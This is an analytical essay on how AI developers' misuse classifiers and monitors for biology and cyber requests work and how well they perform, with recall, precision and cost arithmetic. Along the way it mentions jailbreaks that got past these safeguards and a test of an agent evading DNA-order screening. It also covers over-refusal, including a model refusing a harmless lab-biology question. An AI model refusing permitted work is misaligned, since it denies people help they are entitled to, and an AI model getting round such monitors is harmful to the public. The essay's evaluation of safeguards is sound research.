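*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on synthetic text. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow or block. For example, the list might allow recipes for mustard but forbid instructions for mustard gas. Language models then use the list to generate many requests and answers in each category, which become the training data. When the policy changes, the developers can revise the list and generate new examples without collecting thousands of new human labels.

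The output classifier scores the answer after each new token, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a cutoff.

Synthetic labels, like labels from a jury of language models, don't show whether a response is technically correct. The main advantage of synthetic labeling is that nobody has to inspect each example, but this also means nobody finds out whether a fluently written forbidden procedure would fail.

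The 2025 system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million exchanges, and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic considered both increases small enough for practical use.

### Reading both sides, cheaply

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), changed three parts of the design. First, a single classifier now reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own and still supply the missing piece the user asked for. Reading both should also prevent false alarms like those Wan and colleagues found in a classifier that flagged refusals for mentioning a weapon.

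The second change was a cascade. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the cheap first stage and the stronger second one, and $e$ is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, the average cost per exchange is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5% of exchanges to a second stage, which uses 20% as much compute per exchange as the guarded model. The cascade then adds about 1% to total compute. It also reduces false alarms. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those, users see a wrong refusal in 0.05% of harmless exchanges. These stage rates are invented, but both totals match what Anthropic reports for the real system in production.

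The second stage reviews only what the first one escalates, so developers set a low threshold for escalation in the first and use the second to filter out false positives. OpenAI's two tiers work the same way, although its first tier checks for a topic and Anthropic's checks for signs of harm.

The third change was to add activation probes. While the guarded model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

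$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The guarded model already computes the activations when it generates its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic combines probes with classifiers that read the text. Because the probe uses the larger guarded model's activations, it might also help a monitor with less knowledge than that model.

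The drop from 0.38 points to 0.05% is an improvement for the average user, but the overall rate doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and all the wrong refusals fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system wrongly refused 5% of biology exchanges. Anthropic later revised its biology safeguards for Fable 5, where false alarms affected researchers.

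Anthropic's 0.05% is refusals as a share of traffic, so it also can't be compared with OpenAI's 64.7% precision, which is the share of flags that were correct on a difficult test.

### Newer systems, fewer figures

OpenAI added activation classifiers in July 2026 for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If the model's internal signals suggest that it may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen until a separate check either lets it resume or stops it permanently. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. The smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, has only the older kind of topic classifier and the reasoning monitor.

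For Sol and Terra, the first tier now contains both activation-based and text-based topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. Requiring only one flag should raise recall but also give the second tier more work. OpenAI reports no separate accuracy figures for the activation classifiers, so their contribution is unclear.

It does report recall for the complete system on biology:

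| What the system checked | Recall |
|---|---|
| Requests | 87.7% |
| Answers | 89.7% |
| Overall | 94.8% |

The overall figure is probably higher because the system has two chances to catch each conversation, though OpenAI doesn't define the figure. The request check missed 12.3% and the answer check missed 10.3%. If these misses were unrelated, both checks would fail on only about 1.3% of conversations. If the overall figure counts a flag on either the request or the answer, and both checks covered the same conversations, then both failed on 5.2%, about four times as many. Some conversations therefore seem hard for the monitor whether it checks the request or the answer, so a second check by the same system helps less than it would if the misses were unrelated.

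OpenAI reported precision for GPT-5 but doesn't report it alongside these figures. A monitor that blocked every biology question would have 100% recall, so the 94.8% could reflect better judgment, a lower cutoff or an easier test. The 94.8% also can't be compared with the earlier 83.8%, which came from a different test that covered only the second tier.

The newer test set has broader coverage, combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour that hasn't appeared in real use. OpenAI also reports 93.5% recall on important prompts from testers who attempted six new tasks. These tasks are proxies for helping experts create novel threats, a more serious danger than the one the current safeguards mainly address.

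OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes almost the same two-tier design. Both this card and the previous one state that the reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5, which apparently means the monitor released with that model. If so, the monitor's measured performance stayed about level while the models it monitors became more capable. A level score could still represent progress if the test was updated with harder cases.

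Astra adds a stricter setting that OpenAI can turn on in high-risk situations. The guarded model itself then gives only safe, limited answers to a wider range of dual-use biology requests. Part of the safeguard therefore no longer depends on a separate classifier judging each answer, although something still has to identify the high-risk situation.

The published results include very little about chemistry. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as one domain, and its monitors cover both. But the GPT-5 figures are for biology conversations, and the GPT-5.6 results have rows for biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry. Readers therefore can't tell whether the monitors recognize useful help with a chemical process as well as they recognize useful help with a virus.

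### What outside testers could see

System cards also report how often the guarded model responds safely without any monitor, which is easy to mistake for classifier accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to severe biology requests 94.3% of the time and to dual-use requests 91.1% of the time. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 99.8% and 97.0%. Astra refused 2.2% of benign requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol.

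SecureBio, which made the Virology Capabilities Test, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biology classifiers turned off. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones on BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues' expert-reviewed set of requests. The best systems combine the model's own refusals with classifiers and refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests. OpenAI's classifiers could catch some of the third that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't refuse, but the result doesn't show how many.

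SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes closer to isolating the classifiers' effect. One benchmark asks an AI agent to evade the safety screening that companies apply to DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. With full production safeguards, blocks outside the model raised the refusal rate to 100% for every version. In Mahato's terms, nearly all of the intervention came from the filters rather than the provider's model.

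That is strong evidence that the filters recognize this particular kind of request, but little evidence that they can judge uplift. All the requests on the benchmark had the same forbidden aim, so a topic or category classifier could have blocked them all. SecureBio also describes a case that is harder to judge, in which the unfiltered model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio thought the substitution lowered the direct risk, but that the help might still apply to a dangerous sequence. A monitor that looked only for dangerous sequences could pass such an answer, while one that judged the method could block it.

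After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. This makes users safer, but a test of the final product would no longer show what the classifiers do.

The UK's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that passed every layer of the GPT-5 safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card was published. The research organization FAR.AI found a possible way through the monitoring, but the answers became substantially worse. This loss of quality matters as much for uplift as the breach does, because a degraded answer may not help anyone. A recall figure doesn't reflect that difference, since it counts both breaches as misses.

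### What developers withhold

The safeguards sections in OpenAI's cards are public summaries of longer internal reports. OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers and doesn't publish its scenarios for novel biological threats. Its cards describe the main policy categories but don't give the exact wording. Some outside testers get more information than the public does. For GPT-5.6, the UK institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

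Withholding test cases and exact policies makes sense, because they would show attackers where the boundary lies. There is less reason to withhold aggregate figures such as the share of harmful cases in the test, precision, and how often the expert labellers agreed. OpenAI published precision for its second tier in 2025 without suggesting that doing so was unsafe. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out how many legitimate biologists the system blocks for each dangerous answer it stops.

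### Agreement with a policy, or with an unguarded model

OpenAI's recall and precision figures measure agreement with policy labels. According to OpenAI, subject experts and its own employees validated the test examples for GPT-5.6. Expert involvement makes the labels more credible, especially where they distinguish a general explanation from actionable help. But OpenAI doesn't explain what the validation involved, and an expert could confirm that an answer belongs in the high-risk category without checking that each step would work.

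OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries can conflict with expert assessments because there is no full consensus on dual-use technologies. A monitor's "error" on a borderline example may therefore be a label that a different expert would have chosen.

Anthropic used a different measure when it paid people to attack the 2025 system. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. The main finding was that nobody had gotten an early version of the guarded model to answer most of the test questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model.

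This measure is closer to uplift than a policy label is, because a vague answer that technically breaks the rules scores low. It also has an upper limit, since a filter can't make the model more helpful than it was without one. But the unguarded model's answer can contain a wrong step, as the cloning advice in Hong and colleagues' trial often did. A guarded answer that repeats the wrong step still counts as successful help, because it matches the unguarded one.

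Graders may miss errors even when the reference answer is good, as rubric grading did in the chemistry validation test described earlier. A filter might then look worse than it is because it let through detailed but faulty answers, or better than it is because it blocked only those answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 results and Anthropic's two papers don't report a classifier's accuracy against expert judgments of whether the answers would work. Experts would have to label each test answer for both policy and correctness, and the developer would have to score the classifier against each set of labels. For example, of every 1,000 answers OpenAI's monitor flagged, 647 were correctly flagged under the policy, a precision of 64.7%. If experts found a fatal error in 200 of those 647, the same flags would have a precision of only 44.7% when scored for correctness.

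The closest published evidence is still OpenAI's review of the 46 reports from specialist testers. It shows that the monitor can catch the three useful answers, but not that it can tell them apart from the other 43.

### Why developers favour recall

OpenAI states openly that it tuned its monitors to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, accepting lower precision and some blocked safe uses. The reasoning rests on unequal costs. A false alarm usually costs a researcher time, while a miss could in the worst case contribute to many deaths. If $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and $q$ the probability that an answer is dangerous, blocking the answer has the lower expected cost when

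$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block any answer with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. This policy could be right even if most blocked answers are harmless. Its weak point is $C_M$, the harm assigned to a miss, because missing a forbidden answer that wouldn't work does little harm. Developers who can't tell working answers from faulty ones have to treat every forbidden answer as if it might work, so they accept more false alarms than they would need to with a monitor that could tell the difference.

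In its threat model, OpenAI is less worried about one response getting through a single layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If an attacker needed three answers and the system independently missed 5.2% of such answers, all three would get through only about once in 7,000 tries. Moderate rather than very high recall on each answer might then be enough, and the developer could block fewer researchers.

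But the misses may not be independent. A universal jailbreak that worked on the first answer could get all three through, and the overlap in GPT-5.6's results also suggests that some content is consistently hard to catch. This is a good reason for OpenAI to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and a stronger reason for high recall than the danger of any single answer.

Honest users who need repeated help are also more likely to be blocked at some point. A vaccine researcher who asks 50 harmless questions, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 92% chance of being blocked at least once. OpenAI responds by giving vetted life-science organizations access to some of the dual-use help that it blocks for everyone else, so the decision depends partly on who is asking, not only on what the answer contains.

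## False alarms and missed cases in deployed systems

Anthropic knew that the biology filter was too broad when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the new models could do more real scientific work. In one test, the models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without explicit training for the task.

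Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user each time. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The launch filter checked little more than whether the topic was biology, which is the first of the four questions one can ask about an answer and the easiest for a small classifier. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

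Fallbacks of all kinds, including those for cybersecurity, affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists could expect one in almost any session, so the average is a poor guide to their experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Such complaints can't establish a rate, but Anthropic itself had expected many false positives.

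According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model because of a weakness in the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone and restored it later that summer.

### The August update

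In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution, the written rules behind the training data, to describe permitted uses in more detail. After asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, it produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic therefore says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

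A diagram in the announcement arranges requests along a line from clearly benign through dual-use to clearly harmful. The classifier's boundary lies on the benign side of the dual-use region. Anthropic calls the gap between the boundary and that region a safety margin. Requests in the margin are very likely benign, but the classifier blocks them anyway. The margin is useful because classifier scores are imprecise, and a dual-use request can score a little lower than it should. The August update narrowed the margin but did not remove it.

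The 85% reduction applies to all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Of every 100 fallbacks at launch, about 15 would remain. If the new classifier still catches everything in scope that the old one caught, at most 15 of the original 100 were in scope, and at least 85 were false alarms by Anthropic's definition. If more than 15 were in scope, some of that content now gets through. The announcement doesn't give the figure needed to tell which is true. Its only statement about missed cases is that Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

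A fall in fallbacks can come from a classifier that separates the two kinds of request better, or from a higher cutoff on the same classifier. Suppose that benign and dual-use requests each have a bell-shaped spread of scores of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. If the cutoff is $t$ standard deviations above the benign average, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-t) \qquad \text{recall} = \Phi(d - t)$$

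where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. In this invented example, the launch classifier flags 90% of benign biology requests, and the update cuts that by 85%.

| | $d$ | $t$ | Benign requests flagged | Dual-use requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2 | −1.28 | 90% | 0.05% |
| Same classifier, higher cutoff | 2 | 1.10 | 13.5% | about 18% |
| Better classifier, higher cutoff | 3.5 | 1.10 | 13.5% | about 0.8% |

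Honest users would notice the same improvement in both the last two rows. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at recognizing subtle differences, and detailed rules with fresh training data make that likely. But a filter that blocks nearly everything misses almost nothing, so relaxing it a lot will probably add misses. The rewritten rules may also have moved some content out of scope, and answering an out-of-scope request can't count as a miss, however much the answer helps.

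### What a fallback costs

Fallback changes the earlier calculation about when to block. A refused user gets nothing, while a user sent to Opus loses only the difference between the two models' answers. Let $\Delta B$ be the value that an honest user loses this way, $\Delta H$ the harm that the weaker answer prevents if the user is malicious, and $q$ the probability that the request is dangerous. Falling back is the better choice when

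$$q > \frac{\Delta B}{\Delta B + \Delta H}$$

In the earlier example, a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the cutoff was about 1%. If Opus gives the honest user four fifths of what they wanted and gives the malicious user nothing useful, the cutoff drops to 0.2%. A wide safety margin is then much easier to justify, because each false alarm does only a fifth as much harm.

The argument for falling back to a weaker model depends on that model being nearly as good for honest users and much worse for malicious ones. Both can't be true in dual-use research, where the two groups want the same help. Newer Opus models also aren't especially weak. On a protein-design test reported on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%. Falling back to a model that strong gives little protection unless the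 model has its own filter.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. The conversation then falls back to Opus and stays there. Switching back to Fable 5 may cause another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. Software that calls the model directly gets no automatic fallback unless its developer sets one up, so an unattended research job may stop.

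Users also pay for blocked biology requests, even when the block comes before any output. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It also says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures. Because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the request is out of scope, the rate could be very low even if many scientists lose access.

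### Access for verified biologists

Some of these researchers can get access by showing who they are. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

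Anthropic has since made this arrangement part of its product line. *Made with Fable 5.1* presents Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, with Mythos available only through trusted access programmes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, keeps the same division. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the recently expanded Life Sciences Verification Program. That programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the safeguards for verified users as more permissive for biology, so these users apparently still have some filter. By default, they must let Anthropic keep their Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

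Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much the filter lowers performance on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For protein design, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score, 85.1%, so the two versions can't be compared in a field where the filter is likely to matter most.

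OpenAI has a similar access scheme for life-science organizations. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The scheme is for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety, security and intended work. A biologist at an institution without such an agreement has to work with the standard safeguards.

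### Refusal rates across many models

Outsiders can compare developers by sending many models the same requests and counting refusals. BioTIER, the larger of two recent attempts, has 542 requests. Marshall and colleagues put 249 in the most restricted group, 149 in the group for verified researchers and 144 in the group that models should always answer. The requests range from one sentence to several paragraphs and from casual to academic in tone. Some name no organism, so a filter can't rely on a list of pathogens.

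SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from 10 developers, with the oldest model dating from 2022. Refusal rates on the 398 requests in the two restricted groups ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Every model with downloadable weights refused fewer than half of these requests. Nearly every model answered nearly all the requests in the third group, and none answered fewer than 75%.

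These results look much better than those from BioSecBench-Refusal, where nearly every system refused legitimate tasks more often than disguised threats. The two tests count different things as legitimate. BioTIER treats dual-use research as something the public shouldn't get, so a model scores a point for refusing an unverified vaccine researcher. Most of the wrongly refused requests were also close to the risk boundary, where requests are more likely to come from professionals than from students.

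*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has fewer requests but matches them more closely. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and the requests in each set differ only in the target protein. The benign target is a human protein, the borderline one comes from a pathogen that needs high containment or is on a World Health Organization priority list, and the dual-use one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Each of 19 models answered all 141 requests five times, and three language models classified the answers.

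Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues argue that such rates rank models badly, and they use Youden's J instead:

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Like Mahato's measure of selectivity, J is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so it must have been refusing more of the less risky requests. Running the same kind of test on Fable 5 before and after the August update would have shown whether the classifier had improved or only become more lenient.

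A high J doesn't show that a system can judge uplift. The risk level in RefusalBench depends entirely on the target, so a filter that looked up each target in the official lists would get a perfect score. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to the target, and a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might be the start of a treatment. Refusal counts also miss partial help, and nine of 18 leading models hedged on dual-use requests and then helped.

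In both benchmarks, a refusal alone does not show whether a classifier stopped the request or the guarded model declined it. In RefusalBench, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the route by which users reach the models, because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code. That is weak evidence, since a model trained to decline in a standard way could produce the same pattern.

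The other evidence for a separate filter is somewhat better. When the general instructions given to five of the models were reworded, refusals by the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while refusals by the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A separate filter would produce this stability, but a firmly trained model might too.

SecureBio tested models repeatedly over three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted requests rose by almost 30% because Google had added refusals at the API level, and the model answered as many benign requests as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer restricted requests over time, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. A published refusal rate therefore applies to the system as it was when tested, even if the model's name stays the same. On Fable 5, testers could distinguish the model's own refusals from safeguard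 blocks because the API returns a stop reason when a safeguard blocks a request.

### A refused question about soap

When a model refuses, we also can't tell whether its answer would have been any good. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples, and why this works best in very salty conditions (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Laboratories use the method to remove human DNA before looking for microbes.

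Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights all answered, some at two effort settings. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, scored the eight reports between 60% and 85% and rated them all high on factual accuracy. The cheapest report cost four cents, and the refusal cost two. Constantinides also describes a week when Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short sequence of fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

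The test used one question, and Quick wrote it and graded the answers, apparently knowing which model had produced each. It can't establish how often Opus 5.5 refuses such questions, but it does show a false alarm that denied the user an accurate answer and protected nobody, because other models gave the same help for a few cents.

Quick's marks also reflect a kind of judgement that no moderation model has shown in public tests. The reports often repeated one of two mistaken conclusions from the literature. One was that the method can't detect RNA viruses, but the study they relied on hadn't tested any RNA. Quick could spot this mistake because he knew the research. It couldn't be detected from the writing, which was fluent, or the citations, which were correct.

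### Five biology cases

Missed cases become public much less often. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which includes five cases of biology research from the previous eight months. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. All five cases involved working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and it doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries.

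| Research | What the biology classifier did | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests in May 2026 | The block prompted an investigation |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, while weaker models helped for weeks | Anthropic discovered it in May 2026 but doesn't say how |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Didn't block it; Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour | Not stated |
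| Catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimize them | Let most of it through | Not stated; Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading regional limits |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Let most of it through | Not stated; same ground for the ban, also in May 2026 |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as its developers intended. Anthropic says the classifier blocked every exchange associated with the request. The mention of a military research institute led the company to investigate further, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. But blocking the exchanges didn't stop the research. The platform's operator returned within days of being banned and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' models. Claude also later helped edit the project's research documents.

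In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic counts this as a success because the filters on its better models had limited the researcher to weaker ones. After reading the exchanges, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. That estimate is plausible, but it is based on reading text, without the comparison group that a trial would have.

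Whether the other three cases were misses depends on the policy. Anthropic says the classifier let the toxin and venom work through "by design", because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds. Fable 5's broader rules cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the same requests would probably have been in scope under those rules. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they don't show how well the August classifier works.

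Press accounts blur this distinction. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential instances, and The New York Times used the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In most of the cases, the company closed an account after Claude had helped. The Times also quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the cases are evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research, and says they don't show an imminent threat uplifted by Claude.

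Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits of dual-use biology and prevent the harm, because the text doesn't reliably reveal the user's intent. The poxvirus application supports this, since knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful for weakening the virus and for strengthening it. Anthropic proposes serving such capabilities only to trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions. But the resellers in these cases were already hiding who their customers were, so the checks will have to work against them too.

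### Why outsiders rarely see a miss

Public evidence will contain many false alarms and few misses, whatever the true rates are. This is because a biologist who gets a wrong refusal knows it at once and can post the screenshot, while someone who gets dangerous help has every reason to keep quiet.

The developer has the conversations but doesn't know which ones to read. In the hypothetical service from earlier, with 10 million exchanges, the classifier missed 10 of the 100 that gave real uplift, leaving them among almost 10 million unflagged exchanges. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one missed case, and would have to read about 2.6 million for a 95% chance. Recognizing one would also require the expertise that the classifier lacked.

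Developers therefore look for other signals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. In 2025 the company also reported paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. These methods are more likely to catch users who also break other rules. Two of the five biology cases ended in bans for evading regional limits. Anthropic would not have had that reason to ban a careful researcher using an ordinary account in a permitted country.

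Targeted searches can reveal more. In one, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But such searches require stored conversations, and Anthropic keeps none under some customers' contracts. Since June 2026, it has required conversations with models of Fable's class to be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

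The public then depends on what the developer chooses to publish. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* presents selected examples but doesn't say how many conversations were searched or estimate the share of cases missed. Independent assessors with access to private data could supply some of these figures. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, notes that the company gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess several other risks but has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

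## How far cybersecurity and chemistry answers can be checked

Anthropic had only the text of the exchanges when it judged that the help in the bird flu case was mostly clerical. If the researcher had asked for software, Anthropic's staff could have run it. A computer can do most of the work of checking whether an answer works in cybersecurity, but not in biology or chemistry.

### What it takes to find out

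An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes several tests that grade exploits by running them. In ExploitBench, the model has to attack a version of a browser component with a known flaw. Checking programs award up to 16 points for the stages it reaches, so nobody has to judge whether its answers sound expert. They repeat the test with the memory arranged differently, so an exploit tailored to one arrangement doesn't count. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 points and produced 222 complete exploits in 410 runs.

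Running the code doesn't always show which flaw a model exploited or how serious a flaw is. In ExploitGym, a model has to read a secret file by exploiting a given flaw, but it sometimes gets in through a different one, so a language model then checks which flaw it used. When Anthropic used Claude to look for unknown flaws in published software, a crash proved that something was wrong but not that it was serious. Claude ranked the crashes, and in the first round Anthropic's security researchers validated each finding.

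A laboratory procedure needs materials, equipment and often weeks of work before anyone knows whether it succeeds, and one wrong condition can ruin it. If a procedure has $n$ steps and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole procedure works with probability

$$\Pr(\text{works}) = p^n$$

If an answer has 20 independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%. A rubric that gave a point for each correct step would score the same answer at about 95%.

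The arithmetic is the same for software, but a failed step usually shows up within seconds, and the model or the user can try again. A step that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a laboratory, each attempt may take a week, and the result may not show which step went wrong. A mistake in a laboratory answer can therefore stop a novice completely, as it did in the cloning task, while a mistake in code often only causes a delay. Ignoring correctness probably makes a cyber monitor's judgments of uplift less inaccurate than it makes a biology monitor's.

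### Sorting by kind of task

Developers' published cyber classifiers sort requests mainly by kind of task. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic described the four categories it trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block |
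| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The first category includes debugging malware, so it deliberately covers code that doesn't work yet.

One item in the second category does depend on uplift. Anthropic wanted to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. To apply that rule to a request, a classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and would need up-to-date information on what competing models can do. Anthropic doesn't explain how its classifier does this.

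The same announcement proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks that does take output quality into account. A technique that produces many outputs, only some of them effective, scores lower because the attacker still needs expertise to pick the good ones. The scale also compares a jailbreak with what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be severe. The same jailbreak would add no capability today, because every scanner detects the flaw. But the scale is for grading a jailbreak after someone has reported it, using information that a live classifier doesn't have.

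The Hacker News (2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5's classifier covered offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance and finding flaws. In an internal test with no attempts to bypass the safeguards, the classifier stopped the model from making any progress on these tasks. An outside partner tried harmful single-message requests, including with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These results show strong blocking, but a simple topic filter could achieve them too.

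### Where the 60% came from

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic began allowing the model to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The model still may not develop exploits or search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from.

Anthropic says that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, "in part" because of this change. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, get an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports more cautiously that some users could see this reduction. An intervention can be correct, so false positives and interventions needn't fall together.

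Suppose the interventions did fall by 60%. Let $v$ be the share of the old ones that concerned tasks Anthropic now allows, and $g$ the reduction among all the others. If the newly allowed tasks never trigger the classifier and the mix of requests stays the same, then

$$(1 - v)(1 - g) = 0.40$$

| Share of old interventions on newly allowed tasks | Reduction among the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
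| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 0% |

Anthropic doesn't publish $v$. There is some evidence that $g$ is above zero. Anthropic took sessions from ordinary traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive, and Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The rules already allowed this work before the change. But moving a boundary also lets through the harmless requests that used to lie just inside the safety margin, even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart.

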